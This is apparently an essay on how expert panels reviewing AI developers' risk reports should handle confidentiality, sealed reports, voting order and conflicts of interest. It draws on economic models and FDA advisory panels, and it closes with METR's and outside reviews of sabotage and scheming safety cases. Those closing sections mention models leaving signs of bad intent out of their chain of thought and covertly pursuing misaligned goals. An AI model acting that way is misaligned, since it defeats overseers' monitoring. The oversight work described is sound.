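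An independent test could show that. If two tests are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree 82% of the time, and when they agree they are right 98.8% of the time. Adding members who read only the first test could not achieve this. In the other 18% of cases, the panel learns that one of the tests is wrong and can look for the reason. This depends on the second testers choosing their own time limit and tools, because a test with the developer's settings would probably repeat the error and make the panel more confident in it. Since few panels could repeat every test, the organiser might reserve independent tests for claims that rest on a single source and would change the decision if false, such as the claim that the model cannot do dangerous work unaided.

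## Deciding what is confidential and what is published

Once the five members have their evidence, they will want to know who will read what they write about it. The organiser can decide separately who sees the members' names, individual votes, discussion, conflicts of interest and reasons for their conclusion.

There are two reasons to keep any of these secret. One is that outsiders might misuse the information, for example by copying a developer's methods or getting around a safeguard. A delay often prevents this. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) mentions a US proposal for investment funds to publish their holdings about sixty days late, which regulators thought long enough to stop others from exploiting the information. The other reason, and the paper's main subject, is that members may give worse advice when people are watching. A delay helps less here, because members may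 still be working in the field when the record comes out.

### How being watched changes advice

Prat distinguishes between an outsider seeing what an expert recommended and seeing whether she turned out to be right. One of Prat's examples can be applied to a risk report that is equally likely to be flawed or sound. In this example, half of all experts are strong, which means they always recognise a flawed report but can only guess when the report is sound. The rest are weak and always guess. An expert who does not know which kind she is, and who says what she thinks, is right five times in eight.

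If outsiders learn only whether she was right, honesty is best for her reputation. But if they also learn what she said, she does best to call every report flawed. When a report proves flawed, having called it flawed raises their estimate of the chance that she is strong from 50% to 67%, while having called it sound shows that she is weak. When a report proves sound, their estimate stays at 50% whatever she said. If she calls every report flawed, she is right half the time and outsiders learn nothing about her ability.

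In this example, the expert conforms by saying what people expect a strong expert to say, even if it is unpopular. If strong experts were instead better at recognising sound reports, she would call every report sound. *Decision-making procedures for committees of careerist experts* (Levy, 2007) discusses a more familiar kind of conformity, in which members of an observed panel hide their private views and vote with popular opinion.

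Prat's remedy is hard to apply fully to a panel, because outsiders can usually see whether the developer released the model. An organiser can still conceal what each member recommended and publish how things turned out, such as the score from a longer test. Prat finds that information about consequences is beneficial.

These models also leave out how well members prepare. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2016) contrasts its approach with older research on careers, in which people work harder the more an employer can see. Members of a secret panel might therefore give honest opinions without having read the annex on the test's set-up.

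### Members' names

Publishing the panel members' names lets outsiders check whether any of them has run an autonomy test. Other developers can also use the names to decide whom to hire or avoid. The developer under review probably knows the names already, because it has to give the members access. Withholding the names from everyone else can protect members from pressure, but it also prevents outsiders from crediting a member who found the short time limit or blaming one who missed it.

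What a panel publishes also affects who agrees to serve on it. *Committee Design with Endogenous Participation* (Hahn, 2013) models experts who know how good they are, and assumes that everyone learns the right answer after the vote. Strong experts gain more from a panel that publishes each member's vote, because they are more likely to vote correctly. For a given size and level of pay, such a panel attracts more able members than one that publishes only its decision. Higher pay has the opposite effect, because it makes serving worthwhile for weaker experts too.

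Open panels are not necessarily better overall, because Hahn finds that the best open panel and the best closed one, both with low pay, serve the organiser equally well. Hahn also assumes a large pool of candidates, so low pay never leaves seats empty, but an organiser looking for people who have built autonomy tests may have only a handful of candidates. And if nobody reruns the test, published votes will not show which members were right.

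### Individual votes

Secret votes can cause conformity too. Levy (2007), in *Decision making in committees*, models a panel whose members care about their careers and finds that they go along with existing biases when outsiders see only the decision. For example, if a reform needs more than a simple majority, members vote against it more often, making it even less likely to pass than the voting rule alone would. Publishing individual votes removes this effect, but secrecy combined with the right voting rule may produce even better decisions.

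Suppose the panel needs four votes out of five to accept the risk report. Levy's result suggests that secret voting would make members too inclined to reject it. In Visser and Swank's model, where outsiders also see only the decision, members lean towards whichever decision seems to need more agreement, which here would be acceptance. An organiser therefore cannot tell from theory alone which way a secret vote will lean.

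The choice between public and secret voting also depends on the size of members' biases. Mattozzi and Nakaguma, in *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, find that public voting reduces the biases of competent members, while secret voting reduces those of incompetent ones. Public voting leads to better decisions when biases are large, and secret voting does so otherwise. Their experimental evidence is consistent with this. Public voting is still risky when several members hope for contracts from the developer, even if those hopes make their biases large. The developer would know exactly whom to reward and, by Dal Bó's result, could control a majority vote at no cost.

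Fehrler and Hughes tested three levels of openness. In their model, two members can change the status quo only if both vote to do so. A quarter of members are strong, meaning they know the right answer, and the rest are right 55% of the time. Each member knows which kind she is. The two first say which option their information favours, then discuss how good that information is, and finally vote. Each wants an evaluator, who learns the right answer afterwards, to think she is strong.

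If the evaluator sees only the decision, he must think equally well of both members, so they have every reason to share what they know. Fehrler and Hughes predicted that publishing the votes would make no difference to accuracy, as long as the discussion remained secret. If the evaluator can also follow the discussion, weak members can be expected to refuse to admit that they are weak or to change their position, because a strong member would never need to change hers. Each weak member therefore votes for the option she named at the start, even if her colleague has convinced her that it is wrong.

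In the experiment, 132 students in Zurich each played 20 rounds in groups of two members and one evaluator. The table gives the percentage of decisions that were wrong.

| What the evaluator saw | When the status quo was right | When change was right | Overall | Overall, as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% | 25.3% |
| Decision and votes | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% | 25.3% |
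| Decision, votes and discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% | 33.8% |

The overall rise from 27% to 33% is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The change in the kind of mistake is much clearer. With full openness, panels made fewer unjustified changes but missed about twice as many justified ones, because members who stuck to their first opinions rarely agreed unanimously.

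If an AI panel had to be unanimous to accept a risk report, this pattern would lead to fewer harmful releases and more needless delays. An organiser who worries mainly about harmful releases might welcome that. But if the developer could release the model unless all five members objected, the same stubbornness would lead to more harmful releases.

Contrary to the prediction, publishing only the votes did almost as much damage as publishing everything. When the evaluator could see votes but not the discussion, 19% of strong members lied to their partner about which option their information favoured, and another 5% said nothing. They seem to have wanted to stand out from weaker colleagues. Since evaluators judged each member by her own vote, a strong member lost nothing by misleading her partner. If a panel publishes its votes, an experienced tester might keep quiet about the time limit during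 the meeting and then be the only one to vote correctly.

### Discussion

A published discussion gives outsiders the most information about members, including who changed their mind and who admitted to being unsure. In the experiment, 92% of members told their partner how good their information was when the discussion was secret, but only 50% did when the evaluator was watching. Of the members who claimed to have strong information while the evaluator was watching, 51% were lying.

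That is still more honest than the theory predicts. If such claims had carried no information, 75% of them would have been false, because three quarters of members were weak. Nearly everyone who admitted to being weak was telling the truth. 31% of weak members voted against the option they had first named, though the theory predicts that none would. Evaluators marked them down for it, but this cost them only 0.65 Swiss francs on average. An expert with a career at stake could lose far more by publicly changing her mind.

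The result also depends on members knowing their own ability. Fehrler and Hughes point out that if members do not know it, as in Visser and Swank's model, openness does at least as well as secrecy. Once a member has stated her opinion, her reputation no longer depends on how she votes, so she can change her mind. A tester who has done twenty similar reviews probably knows roughly how reliable she is, but someone on her first panel may not.

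The US central bank's interest-rate committee provides evidence from a real panel. Before 1993, it published how members voted but not what they said. It then began to release full transcripts about five years after each meeting. Transcripts also survive from earlier meetings, when members did not expect outsiders to read them, so researchers can compare what members said before and after the change.

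Meade and Stasavage found that members expressed less dissent in discussion after the change. Hansen, McMahon and Prat, who analysed the transcripts with machine learning, found both conformity and what economists call discipline, the extra effort people make when others can judge their work. According to Fehrler and Hughes, the study found that discussions became more scripted and that younger members, who had more reason to worry about their careers, began to speak more like the chairman. Scripting could be a sign of either effect, because a member who writes out her remarks has prepared them but is less likely to respond to what a colleague has just said.

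This evidence shows how members behaved but not whether they set interest rates better or worse. It comes from one institution, and Fehrler and Hughes note that two groups of researchers have used the same data to support different models. Still, members changed their behaviour even though outsiders could not read the transcripts for five years. Delaying an AI panel's transcript by a year is therefore unlikely to make members speak as freely as they would in private.

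Panel members might instead hold the real discussion elsewhere. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, worried that forced openness would push honest exchanges into meetings held beforehand. In Fehrler and Hughes's model, such pre-meetings would improve decisions, because members could speak freely even though their votes were public. But in their experiment, panels with private discussions and public votes made about as many mistakes as fully open ones. In a different model, Swank and Visser find that pre-meetings can undo the benefits of openness.

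Five panel members could easily confer by telephone before the official meeting. Whoever arranged the call might leave out the doubting member if she were new to the group. The others could then arrive with their minds made up, and there would be no record of whether anyone had mentioned the time limit. An organiser can make such a call less tempting by keeping the official discussion private.

### Conflicts of interest

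If the panel discloses that a member consults for the developer, outsiders can discount her approval. But disclosure can also reduce the damage to her reputation from ignoring the evidence, because if she approves a weak report, people may blame her contract rather than her judgement.

In *Anonymous Accountability*, Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026) propose publishing how many panel members lean each way without naming them. In their model, each expert leans towards one of two answers for a reason an auditor can verify, such as a financial tie or an employer's policy. An expert whose evidence contradicts her leaning is privately worse off if she follows the evidence. She does not know her own ability, and outsiders will judge it once they learn the right answer.

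Each expert files a *sealed report* under her own name, a written assessment that she locks before seeing anyone else's. An auditor announces in advance whether he will publish each expert's leaning, only the number leaning each way, or nothing about leanings. He publishes any information about leanings only after the experts have locked their reports, so they cannot adapt what they write to the make-up of the panel.

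Suppose that three members of a five-member panel lean towards accepting the risk report and two towards rejecting it, and that members rarely go against their leanings. If four members report that it is sound, at least one of them has gone against her leaning, presumably because of the evidence. If experts read evidence correctly 75% of the time, this raises the odds that the risk report is sound from even to about 3 to 1. If readers didn't know how many members leaned each way, all four favourable members might, for all they knew, have leaned towards acceptance anyway.

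Lukyanov and Salakhov prove that, if members behave the same way under both rules, outsiders learn as much about the right answer from the count as from a list of who leans which way. This holds for the yes-or-no reports in their model but not for every kind of report and leaning, and they construct a counterexample in which the names would add information.

The publication rule also changes how members behave. Lukyanov and Salakhov start from a panel on which every member follows her leaning, and calculate how fast the reputational reward for following contrary evidence grows as members begin to do so. In a very large panel, the rewards from naming conflicts, publishing nothing and publishing the count are in the ratio 1:4:5. Secrecy gives a larger reward than naming because it removes the excuse that a named conflict provides. Publishing the count gives the largest because outsiders know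 how many members have leanings but must work out which ones, so each surprising report affects how they read all the others.

Their formula also gives the ratio for smaller panels. The table sets the reward from naming conflicts to 1.

| Members | Conflicts named | Nothing published | Count published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 4.0 |
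| 40 | 1 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Very many | 1 | 4 | 5.0 |

For a lone reviewer, publishing the number of conflicted members is the same as naming her conflict. On a panel of five, publishing the number gives members less reason to follow contrary evidence than secrecy does, but about three times as much as naming does. It gives them more reason than secrecy only at ten members, and then by a tiny margin. Publishing the number also helps outsiders interpret the reports, which secrecy does not.

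The ratio compares incentives, so it does not mean that five times as many members will be candid. Under some conditions, all members follow their leanings if the auditor names conflicts or publishes nothing, but some can follow the evidence if the auditor publishes the count. This result applies only to panels of at least ten whose members read evidence correctly less than about 72% of the time on average. Even on those panels, all members may still follow their leanings.

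If nobody ever learns the right answer, the case for the count is stronger. On the scale in the table, naming conflicts and publishing nothing both start with a reward of zero, while the count gives 1.5 on a panel of five and 3 on a very large one. Members' reports then serve as a check on one another. This could matter in the running case, where the developer might add safeguards instead of rerunning the test. But the calculation covers only the first steps away from a panel on which everyone follows her leaning, and nobody has shown that such a panel would become candid.

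All of this assumes that outsiders cannot guess which way each member leans. Lukyanov and Salakhov acknowledge that an auditor cannot make members anonymous if their affiliations already give them away. The AI safety field is small, and many of its researchers have well-known employers and funders or have written publicly about how dangerous they think AI is. The developer also knows which members it has paid.

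The count may even help people guess. If three members lean towards acceptance and journalists already know which three have worked for developers, they can identify the other two by elimination. If all five lean the same way, the count reveals everyone's leaning. As guessing becomes easier, the incentive on a panel of five presumably falls from 3.1 towards 1.

For a small panel of well-known AI researchers, an organiser might as well name the conflicts, because hiding them would do little to improve incentives and might make the public suspicious. Publishing only the count seems more useful for a panel of twelve or more that includes statisticians and engineers whose views on AI are not public. In either case, the auditor should classify conflicts according to the question under review. For example, a member with shares in a rival company might want this developer's model delayed but oppose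 stricter rules for the whole industry.

### Reasons for the conclusion

Published reasons are useful even to people who do not care who sat on the panel. If the panel writes that the main test allowed only one hour, another evaluator can repeat it with ten, and the developer will find it harder to use the same test in its next report. Publication should also encourage members to check the annex, because they must be able to defend their reasons to the specialists who read them. But members may also leave out tentative concerns or agree on a bland text to appear united.

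In the experiment by Renes and Visser, evaluators learned considerably more about members' ability when they saw statements of confidence as well as the panel's decision. Evaluators who saw the statements also rated members fairly accurately, while those who saw only decisions rated them too low on average. When members' pay depended on the ratings, evaluators rightly gave less weight to confident statements.

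The experiment measured how well evaluators judged the members, but an organiser also needs to know whether the panel's conclusion is correct. Written reasons may help more with that than a confidence rating, because readers can check a reason, such as a claim about a time limit, against the test records.

### A schedule for the running case

The organiser should give members a schedule like this one before they see any evidence, so that they know who will read what they write.

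| Item | During the review | With the conclusion | After a longer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Only the organiser, the auditor and the developer know them | The panel publishes them | No change |
| Individual assessments | Members file sealed reports | The panel publishes the split in the sealed reports, such as four to one, without names | The panel publishes the sealed reports with names, but only if the test settles the question |
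| Discussion | Members meet in private | The panel lists every concern without saying who raised it | The transcript, if there is one, stays secret |
| Conflicts of interest | The auditor checks them | The auditor publishes them by name, because outsiders could probably guess them | The auditor adds any new contracts between members and the developer |
| Reasons | Members draft them | The panel publishes majority and minority reasons, without dangerous details | The panel adds the new score and any details that are now safe to publish |

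Final votes stay secret under this schedule. If outsiders could compare them with the sealed reports, they would see who had changed her mind, and members might refuse to change theirs. This protection fails when a panel must be unanimous to accept a report, because acceptance then reveals that everyone voted for it. Publishing the named reports only after the longer test lets readers judge the doubting member's reasoning against the new score. If nobody runs the test, the reports remain unnamed.

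Publishing a four-to-one split without names may still identify the dissenting member, especially if she is the only one who has run similar tests. She may also have signed a confidentiality agreement that forbids her to discuss the evidence. If the other four leave the time limit out of the published reasons, she could break the agreement by mentioning it herself. The organiser therefore needs to settle her rights before she signs.

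The agreement could let any member attach a short dissent to the panel's conclusion. It would list what the developer can remove from a dissent, such as security details or instructions for misusing the model, and would state that criticism of a test's design is not confidential. The developer would have perhaps ten working days to request cuts, and someone independent of the developer would settle disputes. The published version would mark each cut, while the regulator, or whoever else the panel advises, would receive the full text. Even if the cuts removed all the dissenting member's reasons, she could still say publicly which claim she disagreed with.

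She might have these rights and still be afraid to use them. The developer could therefore promise in the same agreement to pay her in full and keep her access to its models open for a fixed period, whatever she writes. A contract would probably protect her from only some of the consequences of annoying the developer, since it cannot oblige the developer to invite her again.

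## Running the meeting so that concerns are heard

The doubting member would seldom need to publish a dissent if the panel looked into her concern before reaching its conclusion. The organiser can make that more likely by running the meeting in this order:

1. Each member files a sealed report with her concerns and a provisional verdict.
2. A secretary from outside the panel merges the concerns into one list, without names.
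3. The panel discusses every item on the list and puts questions to the developer.
4. All members vote at the same moment.
5. Each member writes down the reasons for her vote.

No study seems to have tested the whole sequence. The evidence for the separate steps comes partly from economic models and partly from the US drug regulator's advisory panels, which changed their voting procedure in 2007.

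### Sealed reports and the order of speaking

A chair who skips the sealed reports will probably ask each member in turn for her view. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001) apply their model of reputation to this situation in *Information aggregation in debate*. As before, a member reports an unexpected reading only if her readings are at least as likely to be right as the expected answer, but now each speaker can change how likely that answer seems to the next.

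Suppose a risk report is as likely to be sound as unsound, and each of the five members reads it correctly 70% of the time. If the first two to speak call it sound, the chance that it is sound rises to 84%. If the third member reads it as unsound, she still thinks it 70% likely to be sound, so she calls it sound too. The last two reason the same way, so the panel learns nothing from three of its five members. The first two speakers have a 9% chance of both misreading the report, in which case nobody corrects them.

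| Members | Panel is right, members speak in turn | Panel is right, members report at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 81.9% | 83.7% |
| 11 | 84.3% | 92.2% |
| Very many | 84.5% | close to 100% |

A panel of five is only slightly less accurate when its members speak in turn than when they report at the same time. But eleven members who speak in turn are only about as accurate as five who report at the same time.

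An old remedy, which the Talmud prescribes for capital trials, is to let the most junior members speak first. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this can fail. In their example, four experts are right 62.5%, 64.3%, 73.5% and 83.3% of the time. If the strongest judges the report unsound and the other three judge it sound, their four judgments together make it 62.5% likely to be sound. But when they speak from weakest to strongest, the first two call it sound, and the third would agree with them whatever her own judgment, so listeners learn nothing from her answer. The strongest expert then outweighs the first two, and the panel wrongly concludes that the evidence points to a flaw. It would have reached the right conclusion if the last two had swapped places.

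When five or more experts have nearly equal ability, no speaking order gets them to reveal all their relevant information. Replacing a member with a more able one can make the advice worse, because her colleagues then defer to her. Sealed reports avoid these problems if the question starts out evenly balanced.

Speaking order also seems to matter on real panels, though not in the way this model predicts. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, Broniatowski's analysis of a US medical-device panel between 1997 and 2005, found that in non-unanimous votes, members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority. If they had been following earlier speakers, they should have been in the majority more often. Perhaps early speakers frame the discussion, and objections raised late persuade fewer people.

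The pattern appeared both when members voted in turn and when they voted simultaneously, although with simultaneous voting it was only just statistically significant. This evidence comes from a single panel, but it suggests that simultaneous voting does not remove the influence of speaking order. The chair could draw the speaking order at random for each item instead of going round the table.

### Whether members should confer before they advise

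Sealed reports work less well when everyone expects the same answer. With the earlier numbers, where members read the evidence correctly 75% of the time and the risk report is 80% likely to be sound, a member who cares about her reputation will write "sound" even if her own reading suggests otherwise.

*Independent versus Collective Expertise* (Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov, 2023) examines whether experts should exchange views before they advise. In its main model, two experts either report separately or talk in private and then send a joint message that does not reveal who thought what. Neither expert knows her own ability, and the truth becomes known later. The experts are honest with each other because neither gains from the other's mistakes.

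Suppose both experts read the risk report as unsound. Combining their readings lowers their estimate of the chance that it is sound from 80% to 31%. Raising the alarm is now better for both their reputations, so they do it, though neither would have done so alone. If their readings conflict, the two cancel out and both experts return to the 80% estimate. Neither wants the organiser to suspect that she was the one who read the report as unsound, so they send the same message as a pair who both found it sound.

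Conferring does harm when the report's soundness is less certain beforehand. If the report is only 60% likely to be sound at the start, experts who report separately are honest. The organiser learns how many of the two read it as unsound, and the probability that it is sound becomes 93% if neither did, 60% if one did and 14% if both did. If they confer, two experts whose readings differ again claim to have found the report sound. The organiser then learns only whether both had doubts, and the probability becomes 14% if they did and 76% if they did not.

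| Chance that the report is sound, before anyone reads it | What separate reports reveal | What a joint report reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Each expert's reading | Only whether both read it as unsound |
| 80% | Nothing | Only whether both read it as unsound |
| 90% | Nothing | Nothing |

Joint reports remain informative until the prior chance of soundness exceeds ρ²(2 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + ρ²), where ρ is the probability that an expert reads correctly. When ρ is 75%, that limit is about 87%, compared with 75% for separate reports. Larger groups can overcome stronger expectations. Applied to five members who start out 90% sure that the report is sound, the model implies that they can still credibly call it unsound if at least four of them read it that way. The published version, *Independent versus collective expertise* (Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov, 2024), likewise concludes that conferring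 becomes more attractive as the number of experts grows.

A panel that expects to find a model safe should therefore confer, because separate verdicts would probably repeat what everyone already believed. But conferring helps only when several members doubt that the model is safe. If only one member has doubts, she hides them when reporting separately, and a joint report conceals them too. Catonini and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which some experts thought was not ready to fly, though the final recommendation concealed their view.

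The organiser can partly avoid this problem by asking narrower questions. Nearly everyone may expect the answer to "Is the model safe?" to be "yes", but the answer to "Would its score rise by at least a fifth if it had ten hours instead of one?" may be less predictable. If members think "yes" and "no" are about equally likely, an honest reply is best for their reputations, and a longer test would show who was right. The sealed reports could ask one such question about each main test, and members could confer once their answers are on file.

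Catonini and colleagues treat separate and joint advice as alternatives, so their model does not show how well combining them would work. A member who has written "sound" in her sealed report may be reluctant to contradict it, though calling the verdict provisional may help.

Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest a different mixture, in which a few experts speak openly before the others give their opinions simultaneously. Suppose the panel's most accurate member, who is right 85% of the time, speaks first. If she judges the report unsound, the chance that it is sound falls from 80% to 41%, and colleagues who are right 75% of the time can give their honest opinions. But if she judges it sound, the chance rises to 96%, and a colleague who doubts it has even more reason to keep quiet. An organiser who mainly wants to hear about isolated doubts should collect the sealed opinions first.

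### Listing and discussing the concerns

The secretary might list the doubting member's concern as "The one-hour limit may have lowered the autonomy score." Because the secretary compiles the list, the other members can't drop this item to appear united. Each concern gets an equal place on the agenda, whether one member holds it or all do, which should reduce the hidden-profile problem. The list leaves out the provisional verdicts and the number of members who raised each item, since these would show which way members were leaning.

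The evidence for this step is indirect. The joint message in Catonini and colleagues' model is also anonymous, but the experts choose its contents. The psychologist Irving Janis blamed several American foreign-policy failures on groups' desire for agreement and recommended that each adviser report to the leader privately. He based this advice on case histories, not experiments. On a small panel, the other members may guess who raised the time limit, especially if only one member has run similar tests.

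There is better evidence that panels need time for discussion. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, used transcripts of US drug and device panels from 2007 to 2020 to estimate a model in which members keep questioning the manufacturer and the regulator's staff or stop and vote. In the model, halving or removing the time for questions generally made correct recommendations much less likely. Most panels behaved as if every member had to agree before questioning could stop, so a majority could not easily cut off a dissenter.

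These accuracy figures are calculated from the model, not measured from what happened to the products. The model also assumes that members learn only from answers they all hear. It therefore supports giving the panel time to question the developer, but it does not show that members share their private doubts with one another.

In the running case, the panel could ask how many of the model's attempts ended because time ran out. The chair should keep the item open until every member is ready to move on. This rule is cautious but unproven, because Canen and Iaryczower found that letting a majority end the discussion had different effects on different panels.

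### The simultaneous vote

Until the summer of 2007, members of US drug panels voted aloud, one by one, in seating order. At the 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, which its manufacturer withdrew five years later, the first member to be called on admitted having hoped not to go first on such a difficult question. Since 2007, all members have voted at the same time, first by raising their hands and later by pressing buttons. They explain their votes afterwards.

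*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study in the journal Management Science, compares 563 meetings held between 1999 and 2016.

| Outcome | Voting in turn | Simultaneous voting |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that were unanimous | 45% | 26% |
| Questions that members put to one another by name, as a share of all questions | 8.0% | 9.9% |
| Drugs that panels recommended for approval | 67% (78 of 116) | 72% (155 of 215) |
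| Recommended and approved drugs that later left the market over safety or efficacy | 8.6% (6 of 70) | 3.4% (5 of 145) |
| Those approved without a boxed warning that later received one | 32.6% (14 of 43) | 8.8% (6 of 68) |

A boxed warning is the regulator's most serious safety warning on a drug's label. Adjusting for differences between meetings, products and members reduces the estimated fall in unanimity from 45% to 32%. Members' speaking times also became more equal, and discussions covered more varied topics. The study measured this variety by how widely the words in each transcript differed in meaning.

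The study's explanation is that someone has less reason to question her colleagues during the discussion if she expects to hear their votes before casting her own. If everyone votes at once, she has to use the discussion to find out what they know. By the study's estimate, more varied discussion accounts for slightly over half of the fall in unanimity.

The evidence that panels made better recommendations is weaker. Only 11 drugs left the market, and the difference between the two periods was not statistically significant. The fall in new boxed warnings was significant, even after allowing for the shorter time that newer drugs had been on sale, but it is based on only 20 drugs. Among drugs that already had a boxed warning, the share that later received a stricter one fell only from 22% to 18%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. But the panels do not seem to have avoided mistakes by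 becoming more cautious, since they recommended slightly more of the drugs they reviewed.

Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, explain the fall in unanimity differently. They analysed 10,466 votes from 1996 to 2014 with a model in which each member has a private reading of the evidence when voting begins. Some members rely only on that reading, while others also consider the votes they have just heard. They estimate that about half of members were willing to follow earlier votes against their own view, and that members did so in about 9% of the votes cast in turn. The second figure is lower because a willing member changes her vote only if her own reading is weak and the earlier votes point the other way.

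Temporary members were more willing than regular members to follow others (55% versus 38%). An AI panel of first-time members might therefore be especially prone to following others.

The Management Science study places the effect mainly in the discussion before the vote, while Newham and Midjord place it mainly in the vote itself. In their simulations, following earlier votes raises the share of unanimous results by 14 to 17 percentage points, which is most of the 19-point difference in their data. But their model has no discussion stage, so it cannot show whether members had asked fewer questions beforehand.

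The Management Science study does not rule out copying. Once it accounts for how varied the discussion was, the remaining effect of the voting method is not statistically significant, but the estimate is imprecise and is still nearly half of the total effect. A drug that is hard to judge might also produce both a wide-ranging discussion and a split vote, without one causing the other. Both explanations could be partly right, since members who have learned little from the discussion have more reason to follow earlier votes.

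An organiser can stop members from copying one another and get them to ask more questions by telling them before the discussion that they will vote simultaneously. Telling them just before the vote would still prevent copying, but it would be too late to prompt more questions.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the new voting method from the effects of other changes made at about the same time. All the panels switched together, so none were still voting in turn to serve as a comparison. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, describe the controversy that preceded the reform. In 2005, the New York Times commissioned a study which found that ten of the 32 members of a panel on Vioxx and similar drugs had financial ties to drug companies. The regulator tightened its rules on conflicts of interest at about the time it changed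 the voting. Fewer members with such ties could also have changed how panels discussed drugs and voted on them.

The Management Science study adjusted for members' declared conflicts. Its results held when the analysis covered only the three years on either side of the change, and when it compared panels with mostly the same members before and after. These checks make a gradual trend a less likely explanation, but they can't rule out another sudden change in 2007. The regulator might also have changed how readily it added warnings to drugs already on sale.

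Newham and Midjord rely less on the comparison over time because they also use the exact order of votes within each meeting, but their result depends on whether their model describes the members correctly. Neither study covers secret voting, because the drug panels' individual votes became public immediately after voting. Members still couldn't copy one another in a simultaneous secret vote, but they might prepare for it differently.

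### Written reasons

The 2007 reform also separated members' votes from their explanations. Urfalino and Costa examined 38 votes from the last two and a half years of the old procedure and found that members often added conditions as they voted. In 2005, 17 members of one panel voted to let Vioxx return to the US market, but six of them qualified their answer. One would have allowed it only for children, and another only at a lower dose. The panel counted all 17 as plain approvals, although the members had not all approved the same thing.

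An AI panel could make the same mistake if a member voted to accept the risk report "provided the developer runs a longer test". To avoid this, the organiser can have the panel vote on each condition that members proposed during the discussion, and then on the whole report.

Many members also gave no spoken explanation of their votes, and the rest usually mentioned a single point without saying why it outweighed the others. Urfalino and Costa contrast this with constitutional courts, whose judges explain their reasoning at length in writing. The contrast suggests that inviting members to comment after a vote will not produce a full account of their thinking, though it does not prove that written reasons would improve a panel's decisions.

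Each member could instead write a few lines about every concern on the list, saying whether it affected her vote and why, before she hears her colleagues' explanations. Someone who voted to accept the report would then have to explain why the one-hour limit did not worry her. If she relied on the developer's assurance that few attempts ran out of time, the doubting member could ask to see the records before the panel published its conclusion.

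## How current AI review bodies compare

Small teams review one developer's evidence about AI risk, and much larger panels assess the whole field. Both publish more about their conclusions than about how their members dealt with one another, so outsiders can usually judge a group's access to evidence better than how candid its members were.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the models themselves that contribute to a catastrophe. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came from a "small team" that saw the full draft, the planned public version, and a critique by Anthropic's own staff. METR does not state how many people were on the team or whether anyone paid for the review.

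METR sent Anthropic a list of specific assumptions to confirm. Some concerned the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. People monitoring a model can read this reasoning for signs of bad intent, but a model may learn to leave out those signs if its training penalises them. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Asking only whether the model was safe would probably not have led to this correction.

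METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's. A single interview is a weak check. If one in five employees knew of a discrepancy, one interview would miss it 80% of the time and ten would miss it 11% of the time.

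An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. The difference does not show how many problems Anthropic fixed, because METR added some issues between versions and raised others outside the draft. One of the remaining significant issues was that the model might pursue misaligned goals without ever writing about them. One of the minor issues resembles the doubting member's concern. METR thought Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with very expensive supporting software, such as a system that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts, and Anthropic's published results did not cover such systems. METR published this point even though it did not think the capability would make the model dangerous.

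Anthropic removed details of how it trains its models, filters training data and compares one model with another. METR judged the cuts reasonable and found that only two affected its assessment. Both concerned how much the models had improved on earlier ones. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this evidence. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind the improvement.

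A confidentiality agreement gave Anthropic the right to check METR's text before publication. Anthropic changed nothing, and METR understood the check was meant to catch confidential information, not to approve conclusions. But that understanding was informal, so it might have protected METR less if the review had been embarrassing to Anthropic.

In 2026, METR began publishing its reviews in pairs. METR (2026) reviewed the February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and then the version it received on 3 March, with an appendix on the differences between the two reviews. It did the same in May for the section on automated research. Unlike in 2025, readers can therefore see which objections METR dropped after Anthropic revised its text. The criticism of Anthropic's evidence that METR published in May does not seem to have damaged the relationship, since Anthropic later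 gave METR more access.

Each review gives METR's joint verdict, so outsiders cannot tell whether a team member disagreed. Not every Anthropic report gets an outside review. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, could have requested one for the August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

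A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers do not share). DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and used tests to argue that Gemini did not meet this requirement.

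*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six outside reviewers, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Each reviewer read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts before the group met. They later divided the work, with two members each checking the logic of one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's results. Barrett and colleagues call METR's reviews the closest work to their own. They credit METR's March 2026 review to five authors, so the two teams may have been similar in size.

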